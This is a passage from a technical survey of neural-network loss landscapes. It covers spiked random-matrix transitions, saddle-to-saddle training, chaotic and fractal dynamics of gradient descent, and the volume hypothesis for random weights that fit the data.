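$$W+t\,I-\theta\,ee^\top,\qquad \theta=\frac{1/\Delta_2}{\sqrt{(p-1)/\Delta_p+1/\Delta_2}} .$$

$W$ is a GOE matrix whose eigenvalues fill a semicircle from −2 to 2. The shift $t$ is larger at lower loss, as in Bray and Dean's Gaussian fields. The vector $e$ is the direction towards $\sigma^*$. The point is a minimum if $t$ is at least 2 and the last term does not make any eigenvalue negative.

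The last term is the signal, and it has no effect on the lowest eigenvalue while $\theta$ is below 1. When $\theta$ is above 1, a single eigenvalue separates from the semicircle, at $t-\theta-1/\theta$, and its eigenvector has a component along $\sigma^*$. This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

The effect on a minimum depends on its height. The highest minima have $t=2$. They are the most numerous and have almost flat directions, which suggests that they have the largest basins. They become saddles as soon as $\theta$ passes 1, because $\theta+1/\theta$ then exceeds 2, and each gains a way down towards $\sigma^*$. Lower minima have a larger $t$, so they remain minima up to a larger $\theta$.

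For $p=3$ and $\Delta_p=1$, the condition $\theta=1$ becomes $x^2=x+2$ with $x=1/\Delta_2$, so the change happens at $x=2$. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues calculated the path of gradient flow at four signal strengths:

| Signal strength $1/\Delta_2$ | $\theta$ | Bad minima | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | exponentially many | stays at the highest minima |
| 1.9 | 0.96 | exponentially many | stays at the highest minima |
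| 2.3 | 1.11 | exponentially many | pauses there, then reaches the global minimum |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | none | pauses briefly, then reaches the global minimum |

At a strength of 2.3, only minima with $t$ below about 2.011 have become saddles. A uniform draw over the remaining minima would almost certainly give a bad one. But gradient flow from a random start almost always succeeds, because the probability of starting in the basin of one of these lower minima vanishes as $N$ grows.

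The threshold is mathematically still a conjecture, because its derivation uses methods from theoretical physics. Two independent calculations, one from the critical points and one from the equations of motion, give the same formula, which matches earlier numerical estimates. Gradient flow is far from the best method for this problem, since the best known algorithm already works at a signal strength of 1.

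*Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) finds evidence for the same mechanism in phase retrieval, the problem that Maillard and colleagues later studied. The training loss fell to zero quickly with 18 or 24 measurements per dimension, but did not reach zero with 6. In a run with 10 measurements per dimension and 2,048 dimensions, the loss first approached the level of the highest minima, and then the Hessian developed a direction of descent towards the answer.

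Finite systems have another way to reach good minima, which works with fewer measurements than the infinite-size threshold. *From Zero to Hero* (2024) tracks the Hessian from the start of training. With enough measurements, the Hessian at a random start has a downward direction that points towards good minima, but it loses this direction as the run descends. Gradient descent can amplify the start's component along this direction in a finite system, even a very large one, but in an infinitely large system that component is zero. Maillard and colleagues probably suppressed this effect by holding the overlap fixed at the start of their runs.

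### From saddle to saddle

When training starts from very small weights, the loss often stays level for a long time, drops sharply, and levels off again. On each plateau the weights are close to a saddle point, and the network's function becomes more complex from one saddle to the next. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics or incremental learning.

A pair of two-weight networks shows how it arises. Let the loss be

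$$\tfrac12(a_1b_1-3)^2+\tfrac12(a_2b_2-1)^2$$

and start all four weights at 0.001. Near the origin the first pair grows at rate 3 and the second at rate 1. The first product reaches half its target at $t\approx2.5$ and the second at $t\approx6.9$. The loss starts at 5, falls to about 0.5, stays there until about $t=5$, and then falls to zero. During the plateau the run is near the saddle where the network has learned the first output and ignores the second. There is also a saddle with the second output learned and the first ignored, which has a loss of 4.5, and the run never comes near it.

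The same reasoning suggests that gradient flow from tiny weights passes very few saddles in the linear autoencoder for which Frye and colleagues counted 2,517 classes of critical points. It would learn the principal directions in order of variance, and so visit only five classes: the all-zero point and the best points that keep one, two, three and four directions. The last of these is the global minimum. This would also explain why searches that start from training paths favour the directions with the largest variances.

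According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved such dynamics for some linear networks and for two-layer non-linear networks on particular data. For a broader class of networks, an earlier paper by Kumar and Haupt describes the first saddle that gradient flow meets after leaving the origin. Whether deeper networks follow this pattern throughout training is still an open problem.

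Networks with ordinary starting weights may take a smoother route. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) evaluates the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones for seven kinds of network. In nearly all of them, the loss fell steadily along the line. Convolutional networks had a low barrier near the start, and one generative model had a bad local minimum on the line, but training had not passed near it. Different random starts led to solutions with higher loss between them. These solutions seemed to come from different ways of leaving the saddle at the origin, like the two branches of $ab=1$. However, training does not follow the straight line, and people had already tuned all seven kinds of network to train well on standard tasks.

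*On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) describes the route for linear networks using a "critical thalweg", named after the line that joins the lowest points of a valley floor. It consists of all networks that already make the best use of their output directions, so changing only the input side cannot lower the loss. It contains every critical point and many other points.

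Take a linear network with one hidden unit and two outputs. Suppose that a perfect fit would explain a variance of $s_1$ in one output direction and a smaller variance $s_2$ in a perpendicular one. A single hidden unit can produce outputs along only one line, at an angle $\varphi$ to the first direction. If the unit makes the best use of this line, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\left(s_1\sin^2\varphi+s_2\cos^2\varphi\right).$$

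The thalweg includes every angle $\varphi$, but the only critical points apart from the all-zero network are the minimum at $\varphi=0$ and a saddle at $\varphi=90^\circ$. The valley floor slopes down from the saddle to the minimum, and a run that has reached the floor can follow it without stopping at the saddle.

Lejay and colleagues ran gradient descent 50 times, for 2,000 steps each, on random data and networks with 200 hidden units. The runs quickly came close to the thalweg, and then the loss fell more slowly. The gradient shrank but never reached zero, and no run reached a critical point other than a minimum. Because the data were artificial and the networks linear, these results are only a first indication of how non-linear networks behave.

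### Where training stops

Researchers usually stop training when the loss or accuracy has almost stopped changing. Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, computed the full Hessian at such points. They trained networks with 25 hidden ReLU units until the error changed by less than 0.001 between two passes through the data, and repeated each experiment eight times. For CIFAR-10, they used features from a larger trained network as inputs.

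| Data | Method | Positive eigenvalues | Negative eigenvalues | Share negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Momentum | 15,877 | 2,383 | 12% | 96% |
| MNIST | Adam | 15,958 | 2,274 | 11% | 96% |
| MNIST | Adagrad | 15,136 | 3,123 | 16% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Momentum | 6,063 | 410 | 6% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 4,701 | 1,515 | 23% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adagrad | 6,242 | 272 | 4% | 95% |

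The remaining eigenvalues, about 8% in the first row, were zero. Sankar and Balasubramanian concluded that training converges to degenerate saddles, which they call "good saddles" because the networks perform well there.

The theorem of Lee and colleagues makes this interpretation doubtful. Gradient descent with small steps has no chance of converging to a point with even one negative eigenvalue, and these points have hundreds or thousands. More likely, the runs had not converged. A stopping rule based on the change in error can be triggered on a gentle slope as well as at a critical point, and gradient descent moves away slowly along directions of small negative curvature. If the curvature is −0.001 and the step size is 0.1, an offset in that direction grows by a factor of 1.0001 per step and takes about 46,000 steps to grow from 0.01 to 1. A run can therefore look finished for many passes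 through the data while it is still moving downhill.

Fort and Ganguli report that a classifier's Hessian typically has as many large positive eigenvalues as there are classes, ten for MNIST, and that most of the gradient lies along the corresponding eigenvectors. Each step therefore moves the weights very little in the thousands of other directions, including those with slight negative curvature, so movement in the latter would be easy to miss.

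Many classifiers cannot end training at a critical point. Suppose that a network classifies every training example correctly, and that training uses cross-entropy without a penalty on the weights. Multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by a number slightly above 1 makes every correct answer more confident and so lowers the loss, which means the gradient cannot be zero, however long training has run. With two classes, the loss on an example is about 0.0067 when the correct class's output is 5 higher than the other's, and about 0.000045 when it is 10 higher, but it is above zero for any finite difference. Neither version of the counting measure gives any weight to the end point of such a run, because both count only critical points.

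## Roughness, chaos and fractal boundaries

Much of the theory in the previous section assumes steps so small that the loss falls steadily. Steps in practice are often larger, and a tiny change in the starting weights can then change where a run ends. In dynamical systems theory, "chaos" usually means this sensitivity, but researchers also call a loss surface "chaotic" when its plots look irregular or when it is rough at many scales. These three properties are separate, and gradient descent can be chaotic even on a smooth surface with only two minima, both global.

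### Plots of the loss surface

Nobody can draw a surface over a million weights, so researchers plot the loss on a flat slice through it. They choose a centre $\theta^*$, usually the end of a training run, and two random directions $\delta$ and $\zeta$, and plot

$$f(\alpha,\beta)=L(\theta^*+\alpha\delta+\beta\zeta).$$

Rescaling symmetries distort such plots, as they distort distances. In the two-weight network, adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss to 0.022 at $(1,1)$ but to 0.52 at the equivalent point $(10,0.1)$. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) corrects for this with filter normalisation, which rescales each filter of the random direction to the length of the matching filter in the trained network. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer, or the incoming weights of one unit in a fully connected layer.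 Each weight of the two-weight network then moves in proportion to its own size, and a 10% increase in both gives a loss of 0.022 at either point.

The correction changed their conclusions. They trained a nine-layer image classifier with batches of 128 and of 8,192 examples. On uncorrected plots, the small-batch solution looked flatter, but adding a penalty on large weights reversed the order. On corrected plots, the small-batch solution was slightly flatter with or without the penalty, which matched its better performance on new images in both cases.

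Li and colleagues then compared networks with and without skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. They trained networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10. Without skip connections, the slice through the 20-layer network's loss surface was smooth and nearly convex. At 56 layers, the slice had large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the solution at the centre, and at 110 layers it was even more irregular. A 156-layer network without skip connections did not train. With skip connections, the contour at a loss of 0.1 had almost the same size and shape at 20 and 110 layers. Making the 56-layer network wider also made the slice smoother.

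They call the irregular plots "chaotic" and suggest that this irregularity explains why some networks are hard to train. A randomly initialised network typically has a loss below 2.5. In the smooth plots, the central bowl rises to a loss of 4 or more, so a random start probably lies inside it. In the irregular plots, the bowl ends at a lower loss. The inference is plausible but indirect, because a random start almost never lies on the plotted slice.

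A slice also hides a good deal of the surface:

- As in Fort and Scherlis's measurements, averaging over eigenvalues can make a slice look convex at a point with thousands of directions of negative curvature. Li and colleagues therefore computed the most negative and most positive eigenvalues at each plotted point. In one convex-looking network, the negative curvature was less than 1% of the positive over a large region. This rules out strong negative curvature but not many slightly negative directions.
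- A dip in a slice need not be a minimum, because the loss may fall in a direction outside the slice. Two dips with a ridge between them may also belong to one valley. Huang and Deng conclude from the work on mode connectivity that wide, connected valleys describe the surface better than separate basins do.
- Random directions miss the path of training. In $n$ dimensions the average cosine between two random directions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or 0.0008 for a million weights, so almost none of a run's movement shows up on the plot.

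For the third problem, Li and colleagues replaced the random directions with the first two principal directions of the training path, which captured 40% to 90% of its variation. They take this as a sign that training moves in very few dimensions. This is weak evidence because the first two principal directions of a long random walk in a high-dimensional space capture about 76% of its variation. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* proposes a way to summarise more than two directions at once.

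### Roughness at many scales

A fractal surface has new irregularities however far one zooms in, whereas a plot shows irregularity at only one scale. The Hölder exponent $H$ measures roughness at a point. Within a small distance $r$ of that point, the loss changes by up to about $r^H$. On a smooth slope, a step 100 times shorter changes the loss 100 times less. With $H=0.7$ it changes the loss only 25 times less, and with $H=0.3$ only 4 times less. A surface is multifractal if $H$ varies from place to place.

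Ly and Gong (2025), in *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*, built an artificial surface of this kind over two variables, with $H$ between 0.3 and 0.7. Its flatter minima tended to lie in its smoother regions, where they formed clusters. Losses on the surface ranged from 0 to 3.2. In one cluster, every minimum had a loss between 0.34 and 0.50, and a path could connect any two of them without its loss rising above 0.5.

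They compared this model with a real network by taking filter-normalised slices through a 16-layer image classifier after 1, 10 and 20 passes through CIFAR-10. The slices' exponents varied widely, and their range extended towards smoother values during training. An earlier study, *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020), estimated roughness from the points that training visits and also found that runs move from rougher to flatter regions.

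A real loss surface cannot be fractal at every scale. If the activation functions are smooth, so is the loss, and any small enough patch of it looks flat. Ly and Gong's artificial surface is also rough only down to the spacing of the grid they built it on. Török and Bartha, in *Multifractal Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, therefore measure roughness at finite distances along training runs. Roughness at these distances is more relevant to training, because a step jumps over details much smaller than itself.

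### Chaos on a smooth surface

Chaotic training needs no roughness at all. Take the loss

$$L(x)=\tfrac14(x^2-1)^2,$$

which has minima of zero loss at $x=\pm1$ and a hill of height 1/4 between them. Gradient descent with step $h$ gives

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t),\qquad f(x)=x\,(1+h-hx^2).$$

The two-weight network follows the same rule if it starts with $a=b=x$, because both of its weights then change by $-h\,x(x^2-1)$ at each step.

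Near a minimum, each step multiplies the displacement from it by $f'(\pm1)=1-2h$. This factor lies between −1 and 1 only if $h<1$. With larger steps, the run overshoots the minimum by more each time and cannot settle there.

What happens next depends on whether the run can settle into a cycle. Suppose it alternates between $x$ and $y$, so that $y=f(x)$ and $x=f(y)$. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives $xy=1/h$ and $(x+y)^2=1+3/h$ for a cycle around one minimum. At $h=1.1$ the two values are about 1.116 and 0.815. Two steps multiply a small deviation from the cycle by

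$$f'(x)f'(y)=9-2(1+h)^2,$$

which falls below −1 when $h$ exceeds $\sqrt5-1\approx1.236$. The run then needs four steps to return to the same value, then eight, then sixteen, with each doubling following sooner than the last.

| Step $h$ | Behaviour from a typical start near the minima |
|---|---|
| below 1 | settles at a minimum |
| 1 to 1.236 | alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to about 1.30 | cycles of 4, 8, 16 and more values |
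| about 1.30 to 2 | chaotic for many step sizes, periodic for others |
| above 2 | diverges |

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses the same function, apart from a constant, as a toy model of training, and its simulations show this sequence.

The Lyapunov exponent makes "chaotic" precise. If two runs are a tiny distance apart, a step multiplies that distance by $|f'(x)|$, so the average growth rate is

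$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\ln|f'(x_k)|.$$

The distance grows like $e^{\lambda t}$ until it is no longer small. A positive $\lambda$ in a run that stays bounded indicates chaos. For a run that settles at a minimum, $\lambda = \ln|1-2h|$, which is negative. For the two-value cycle at $h=1.1$, $\lambda$ is about −0.86.

At $h=2$ the exponent is exactly $\lambda=\ln3\approx1.10$. Substituting $x=\sqrt2\cos\varphi$ turns the update into $x_{t+1}=-\sqrt2\cos3\varphi_t$, so each step triples the angle, apart from the sign. Two runs whose angles differ by $10^{-12}$ become unrelated after about 25 steps.

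The run keeps moving forever, with an average loss of 1/8. The surface is unchanged, with two minima that both fit perfectly. If we cut the step size to 0.1 at any moment, the run settles at the minimum on its side of zero.

### The edge of stability

With many weights, one step multiplies a small difference between two runs by the matrix $I-\eta H$, where $H$ is again the Hessian. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the size of the difference is multiplied by $|1-\eta\lambda_i|$. The difference shrinks if $\lambda_i$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$, and grows if $\lambda_i$ is negative or above $2/\eta$. On a quadratic bowl with curvature above $2/\eta$, gradient descent diverges.

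Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that neural networks often train at this limit. During full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue comes to hover at or just above $2/\eta$, and the loss then rises and falls from step to step but still declines over longer periods. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, explain why such runs do not diverge. They found that a neural network's loss grows more slowly than a quadratic function near a minimum. The function $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is a simple example. Its curvature at the minimum is 1, the same as that of the bowl $x^2/2$, where a step size of 3 would double the distance from the minimum at every step. On $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, the slope grows more slowly with distance, so a run with the same step size that starts near the minimum moves outward only until it alternates between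 about 1.12 and −1.12. Ma and colleagues trace the slow growth in a two-layer network to training examples of different magnitudes.

Similarly, in the double well with $h$ above 1, the curvature of 2 at each minimum exceeds $2/h$, but the average curvature over the interval between the cycle's two values is exactly $2/h$. This cycle has a negative Lyapunov exponent, so a run can pass the stability limit without being chaotic.

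In their multifractal model, Ly and Gong find that chaos usually sets in at the edge of stability. Across the step sizes that produce this regime, their estimated exponents had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so the average was positive but some estimates were probably negative. Ly and Gong argue that the instability helps training by moving it out of rough regions and into smooth ones with flat minima. They derive this from an artificial surface. Their measurements on real networks are consistent with it but do not test the mechanism.

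### Fractal boundaries between starting points

Starting points can have a chaotic boundary even when the step is small enough for some minima to be stable. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove this for the loss $\frac12(u^\top v-y)^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of weights. The two-weight network is the case with one weight in each vector and $y=1$. With $S=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2$ at the start, the largest step that still leads to a global minimum is

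$$\eta^*=\min\left\{\frac1{|y|},\ \frac{8}{S+\sqrt{S^2-16\,y\,(u^\top v-y)}}\right\}$$

for almost every start. From the point $(2,-1)$ in the two-weight network this gives 0.59.

For a fixed step size $\eta$, the starting points that converge fill a region with a smooth boundary, apart from a set of zero volume. It is therefore easy to predict whether a run will converge, but near the boundary it is hard to predict where. Any ball around a boundary point, however small, contains starting points that lead to global minima with arbitrarily large weights and others that lead to the saddle at the origin. Even ignoring outcomes of probability zero, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the point of convergence can take any value from the lowest possible up to $2/\eta$.

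The mechanism resembles the tripling of angles in the double well. Gradient descent stretches and folds a region around the boundary so that it covers itself three times. The number of distinguishable runs of $N$ steps grows at least as fast as $3^N$.

A penalty on large weights makes even convergence hard to predict. The boundary between starting points that converge and those that don't becomes a fractal containing three smaller copies of itself, and Liang and Montúfar estimate its dimension at 1.249. If we know a starting point in the plane only to within $\varepsilon$, the share of starts whose outcome is uncertain shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2-D}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the boundary. Ten times more precision reduces this share tenfold for a smooth curve, but only 5.6-fold for $D=1.249$. Runs that converge end at either the nearest global minimum or the farthest one, and near parts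 of the boundary, arbitrarily small regions contain starts that lead to each. With a step size below roughly half the convergence limit, runs that converge always end at the nearest minimum.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. They did many runs of 5,000 steps from the same starting weights, varying the step size $\eta$. At moderate step sizes, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training closely followed the curve $2/\eta$. At larger step sizes, it varied unpredictably from run to run, over almost the whole range below $2/\eta$.

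They then fixed the step size, added a weight penalty and varied the starting weights over a random two-dimensional slice. The starting points that led to global minima, to sub-optimal solutions and to divergence formed interwoven fractal patterns. The final loss therefore depended on tiny differences in the starting weights, unlike in the two-weight network, where all the minima are equally good.

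### Basins full of holes

Most starts still lie at a safe distance from a fractal boundary. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) describe a more extreme case, the riddled basin. Every neighbourhood of a start in such a basin, however small, contains a positive share of starts that lead somewhere else. This makes the destination of a run unpredictable, whereas chaos affects its path.

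Riddling arises in a network with two tanh units and four weights, trained by gradient descent on eight random examples with a step size of 2.7.

1. By the symmetry between the two units, the weights that make them identical form a plane that a run cannot leave.
2. Within the plane, training is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.119.
3. Runs that start near the plane approach it on average, since the largest exponent for differences between the two units is −0.019. But the growth rate fluctuates. Over stretches of 32 steps it was positive 28.9% of the time, and over stretches of 512 steps 0.7% of the time.
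4. During such a stretch, a run can escape from the plane and end elsewhere, either where the two units are exact opposites or in divergence. Because the chaotic motion visits every part of its range, escape routes exist close to every point of the basin.

Ly and Gong ran 10,000 pairs of starting points at each separation $\varepsilon$ and counted how often the two ended in different places. The share that did fell only as $\varepsilon^{0.080}$, so halving it would require making $\varepsilon$ about 5,800 times smaller.

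Their main test on a larger network used a 12-layer image classifier with tanh units, trained on handwritten digits with half of the labels randomised. Runs differed in which units of the last hidden layer ended at zero. A 255 by 255 grid of starting points in one slice of weight space led to 1,772 different sets of zeroed units. The chance that two starting points led to different sets did not depend on the distance between them, over ten orders of magnitude. Changing only the last binary digit of a weight led to a different set 47.7% of the time. Runs on a deterministic processor gave the same result, so random rounding errors cannot explain it.

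The functions these networks computed differed much less. Two networks trained from nearly identical starting points disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs, and this figure also did not fall as the starting points moved closer together. In most settings Ly and Gong tested, smaller steps made the results reproducible but worsened training performance. A simulation cannot prove that a basin has holes at every scale, and Ly and Gong claim only signs of riddling for the large networks.

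### Chaos early in training

A run can be chaotic at first and still converge, which researchers call transient chaos. Jiménez-González and colleagues measured it in a network with 64 hidden tanh units, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits by full-batch gradient descent. They took 50 random initializations, made five copies of each with every weight changed by at most $10^{-8}$, and tracked the distance between each copy and its original.

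At a step size of 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps, at an average rate of 0.68 per step, and then levelled off. That rate was enough to multiply the distance by several hundred million. There was no such growth at small step sizes, and the transition occurred at step sizes between about 1 and 10.

The network needed the fewest training steps to reach 90% accuracy on new images at a step size near 7.5. This was also about where nearly all starts began to show exponential growth. The pattern was similar with other activation functions, a second hidden layer, a convolutional network and two other data sets.

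Jiménez-González and colleagues conclude that chaos speeds up training by helping the run explore. Their results do not rule out a simpler explanation. Larger steps cover more ground, so training should get faster until instability starts to do harm. The best step size would then lie near the onset of chaos whether or not chaos helps. They used gradient descent without random batches and list the effect of batches as an open problem.

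### Fractal boundaries between learning rates

The boundary between successful and failed training can also be fractal when the starting weights are fixed and only the step sizes vary. Sohl-Dickstein showed this in 2024 for networks with 16 hidden units, and found boundaries with dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that such boundaries do not need a complicated loss.

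*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) extended the experiment to a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network had 95,973 weights and learned to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. Torkamandi trained it repeatedly from the same starting weights, varying two learning rates over a grid, one for the attention layers and one for everything else.

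A stable region gave way to a mixture of success and failure. In one part of this mixture, the boundary between success and failure had a fractal dimension between 1.96 and 1.98 at four magnifications, the finest with a resolution of $10^{-11}$. In two other parts, the dimension was about 1.8 and between 1.54 and 1.58. With a dimension of 1.98, knowing the learning rates ten times more precisely would reduce the share of settings whose outcome is uncertain by only about 5%.

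Dimensions this close to 2 do not by themselves distinguish a fractal from noise, because the boundary would also have dimension 2 if a coin flip decided success or failure at each grid point. Torkamandi's definition of success also has sharp cut-offs, such as requiring the average of the latest losses to be below 0.4, so two nearly identical runs can be classified differently.

### Forecasting a chaotic system

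When a network learns to predict a chaotic system, such as the weather, the chaos makes the loss surface rough. A forecasting model usually predicts the next state, then uses that prediction to predict the one after. The training loss averages the errors over a chosen number of steps, called the forecast horizon $T$.

Suppose that the true system triples an angle at every step, and that the model also adds an unknown constant $c$, measured in full turns. The correct value is $c=0$. After $k$ steps the model's error is

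$$c\,(1+3+\dots+3^{k-1})=\frac{3^k-1}{2}\,c$$

turns. Let the loss for that step be $1-\cos(2\pi\cdot\text{error})$, which is zero whenever the error is a whole number of turns. As $c$ goes from 0 to 1, the loss for step $T$ passes through $(3^T-1)/2$ minima. That is 4 for $T=2$ and 29,524 for $T=10$, and the number grows like $e^{\lambda T}$ with $\lambda=\ln3$, the system's Lyapunov exponent.

Averaging over the steps turns many of these into bad minima. For $T=2$ and $c=1/2$, the first forecast is half a turn off and the second is two full turns off, so the average loss is 1. Small changes in $c$ increase this average, although it is zero at $c=0$.

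*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) derives the same growth for models that already approximate the system well. The error caused by a small change in the weights grows like $e^{\lambda T}$, and so does the gradient. But the loss is bounded, because the system's states stay within a bounded region. A steep function with a limited range has to turn back repeatedly, so the number of maxima and minima along a line through weight space also grows like $e^{\lambda T}$. For periodic systems, that number grows only in proportion to $T$.

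These are extrema along a line. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues point out that the full surface need not gain any local minima, because a line can cross a single winding valley many times. In a model with one parameter, as in the example above, the extrema are extrema of the full loss. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every time step and have a related problem with exploding gradients, but the proof does not yet cover them.

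Long training horizons also have an advantage, since a model that predicts well far ahead must also predict well over short periods, but not necessarily the reverse. In experiments on four simulated systems, the error was lowest at an intermediate training horizon, rarely the one used for testing. Results were similar for climate simulations, sea temperatures and share prices.

### Measuring basins when runs are chaotic

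Chaos intermixes the basins of a surface's end points, so it does harm only if some of those end points are bad. Suppose we run gradient descent on the double well with $h=2$ for ten steps and then reduce $h$ to 0.1. The sign of $x$ after the tenth step decides which minimum the run reaches. As the start varies from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$, this sign changes $3^{10}=59{,}049$ times, so the two basins form 59,050 alternating intervals. With 50 steps at $h=2$ instead of ten, we would need to know the start to about 24 decimal places to predict the outcome. This does no harm here because both minima have zero loss. By symmetry, each basin covers exactly half of the interval.

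The strips make each basin hard to map, but its total size is easy to estimate. A method that moves outwards from a minimum until runs start to end elsewhere would find only one strip. Independent random starts avoid this problem because the estimate's error depends on the number of runs, not the shape of the basins. With 1,000 runs, the estimated share would nearly always be within about three percentage points of one half. The same holds for Safran and Shamir's failure rates, which also came from 1,000 runs each.

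The end points of chaotic runs can also follow a regular distribution. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) reduces each training run on handwritten digits to a single number per step and measures the distances between the final values of runs from nearly identical starts. After rescaling, these distances had the same skewed distribution whichever starting point was perturbed.

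## Drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data

Gradient descent is not the only way to find weights that fit a training set. One can also draw weights at random, check whether they fit, and draw again if they don't. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, call this Guess and Check. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives the procedure in four steps:

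1. Choose a small threshold $\varepsilon$ for the training loss.
2. Draw all the weights from a fixed distribution, such as a uniform one, without using the training data.
3. Compute the training loss.
4. If the loss is at most $\varepsilon$, keep the weights and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note that a set of weights drawn at random and kept because it fits the data has the same distribution as a single draw from the volume measure restricted to weights that fit. Statisticians call this restricted distribution a posterior.

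Guess and Check keeps only weights whose loss is below a threshold, so it cannot return bad minima or high saddles. Drawing critical points can return both, and most of those in Coetzee and Stonick's list for XOR are saddles or minima that misclassify. Guess and Check therefore gives no information about how many bad minima a surface has. It is relevant only to the other meaning of "bad", a perfect fit to the training data that fails on new data.

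### What each extra example costs

If one draw fits with probability $p$, Guess and Check needs $1/p$ draws on average. That is about 20 for the two-weight network with weights between −2 and 2, and about 1,300 for Bland's XOR network with step units.

The number of draws needed rises quickly with the number of training examples $n$. With two classes, a function that answers at random gets every example right with probability $2^{-n}$. At a thousand draws per second, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 draws on average, or about a minute. Fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion draws, or 50 days, and fitting 64 would take $1.8\times10^{19}$ draws, or nearly 600 million years. With ten classes, fitting just 30 examples would take about $10^{30}$ draws.

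Real networks do not answer at random, so fitting the data can take more or fewer draws than it would if they did. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that random networks often give the same answer for every input, which makes a small training set harder to fit. In Bland's network, an extreme case, most draws give a constant output, and XOR is about 80 times rarer than if all 16 functions of the four inputs were equally likely.

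Fewer draws are needed if the networks that fit the data generalise. Among networks that fit $n$ examples, the share that also gets the next one right is, on average, their accuracy on new data. At 90% accuracy, each further example multiplies the number of draws needed by $1/0.9\approx1.11$ instead of 2. This growth is still exponential, and 100 more examples at this accuracy would multiply the number of draws by about 38,000.

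### The volume hypothesis

A large network can fit its training data and still fail on new data. According to *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk by Chiang, the small image classifier LeNet can fit its training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that weights that generalise fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data. If so, a method that picks from this space without preferring bad weights would probably pick good ones. Networks would then generalise because of the loss landscape, which the architecture shapes, and not because of gradient descent.

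The hypothesis claims that a typical random fit generalises well and that gradient descent does about as well as a typical random fit. The second claim can be false even if the first is true. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, training draws weights exactly from the posterior. In the weaker version, the chance that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume. They think the strong version is probably false for real networks but endorse the weaker one, which would make the basin measure of each region of good fits proportional to its volume measure.

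Random weights that fit the data are likely to generalise if the true function is not too rare among random draws. If each draw has probability $p$ of computing the true function, Guess and Check stops after at most $1/p$ draws on average, because the true function always passes. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs passes $n$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. The chance that the search stops at such a function is therefore at most about $e^{-\epsilon n}/p$. If $p$ is one in a million and $n=1{,}000$, this is about 1.5% for $\epsilon=1.8\%$. The error is at most roughly $\ln(1/p)/n$, whatever the number of weights. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace this reasoning to earlier papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues.

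The outcome depends on $p$, which can be surprisingly large in a big network when a small one can compute the true function. Suppose a network has $D$ layers of $W$ units, but $w$ units per layer are enough. The other units can have any incoming weights, as long as their outgoing weights to the useful units are negligible. Only the weights into the useful units are constrained, about $wW$ per layer. For $w=5$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, that is about 50,000 of the network's 9 million weights.

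Buzaglo and colleagues used this count for weights that take a limited number of values, where "fixed" means equal to one of them. With continuous weights, an exact match has probability zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to continuous weights in ReLU networks by showing how far each fixed weight can move before the function changes noticeably. If a network with $d$ layers of $w$ units matches the true function closely, the error of a random fit is at most of order

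$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. In the example with $d=3$, the bound is below 100% only with well over 150,000 training examples, so it doesn't explain success on small data sets. Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. In that case the bound on the error grows like $W$ times the fraction of wrong labels, so for a network 1,000 units wide it becomes empty when more than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

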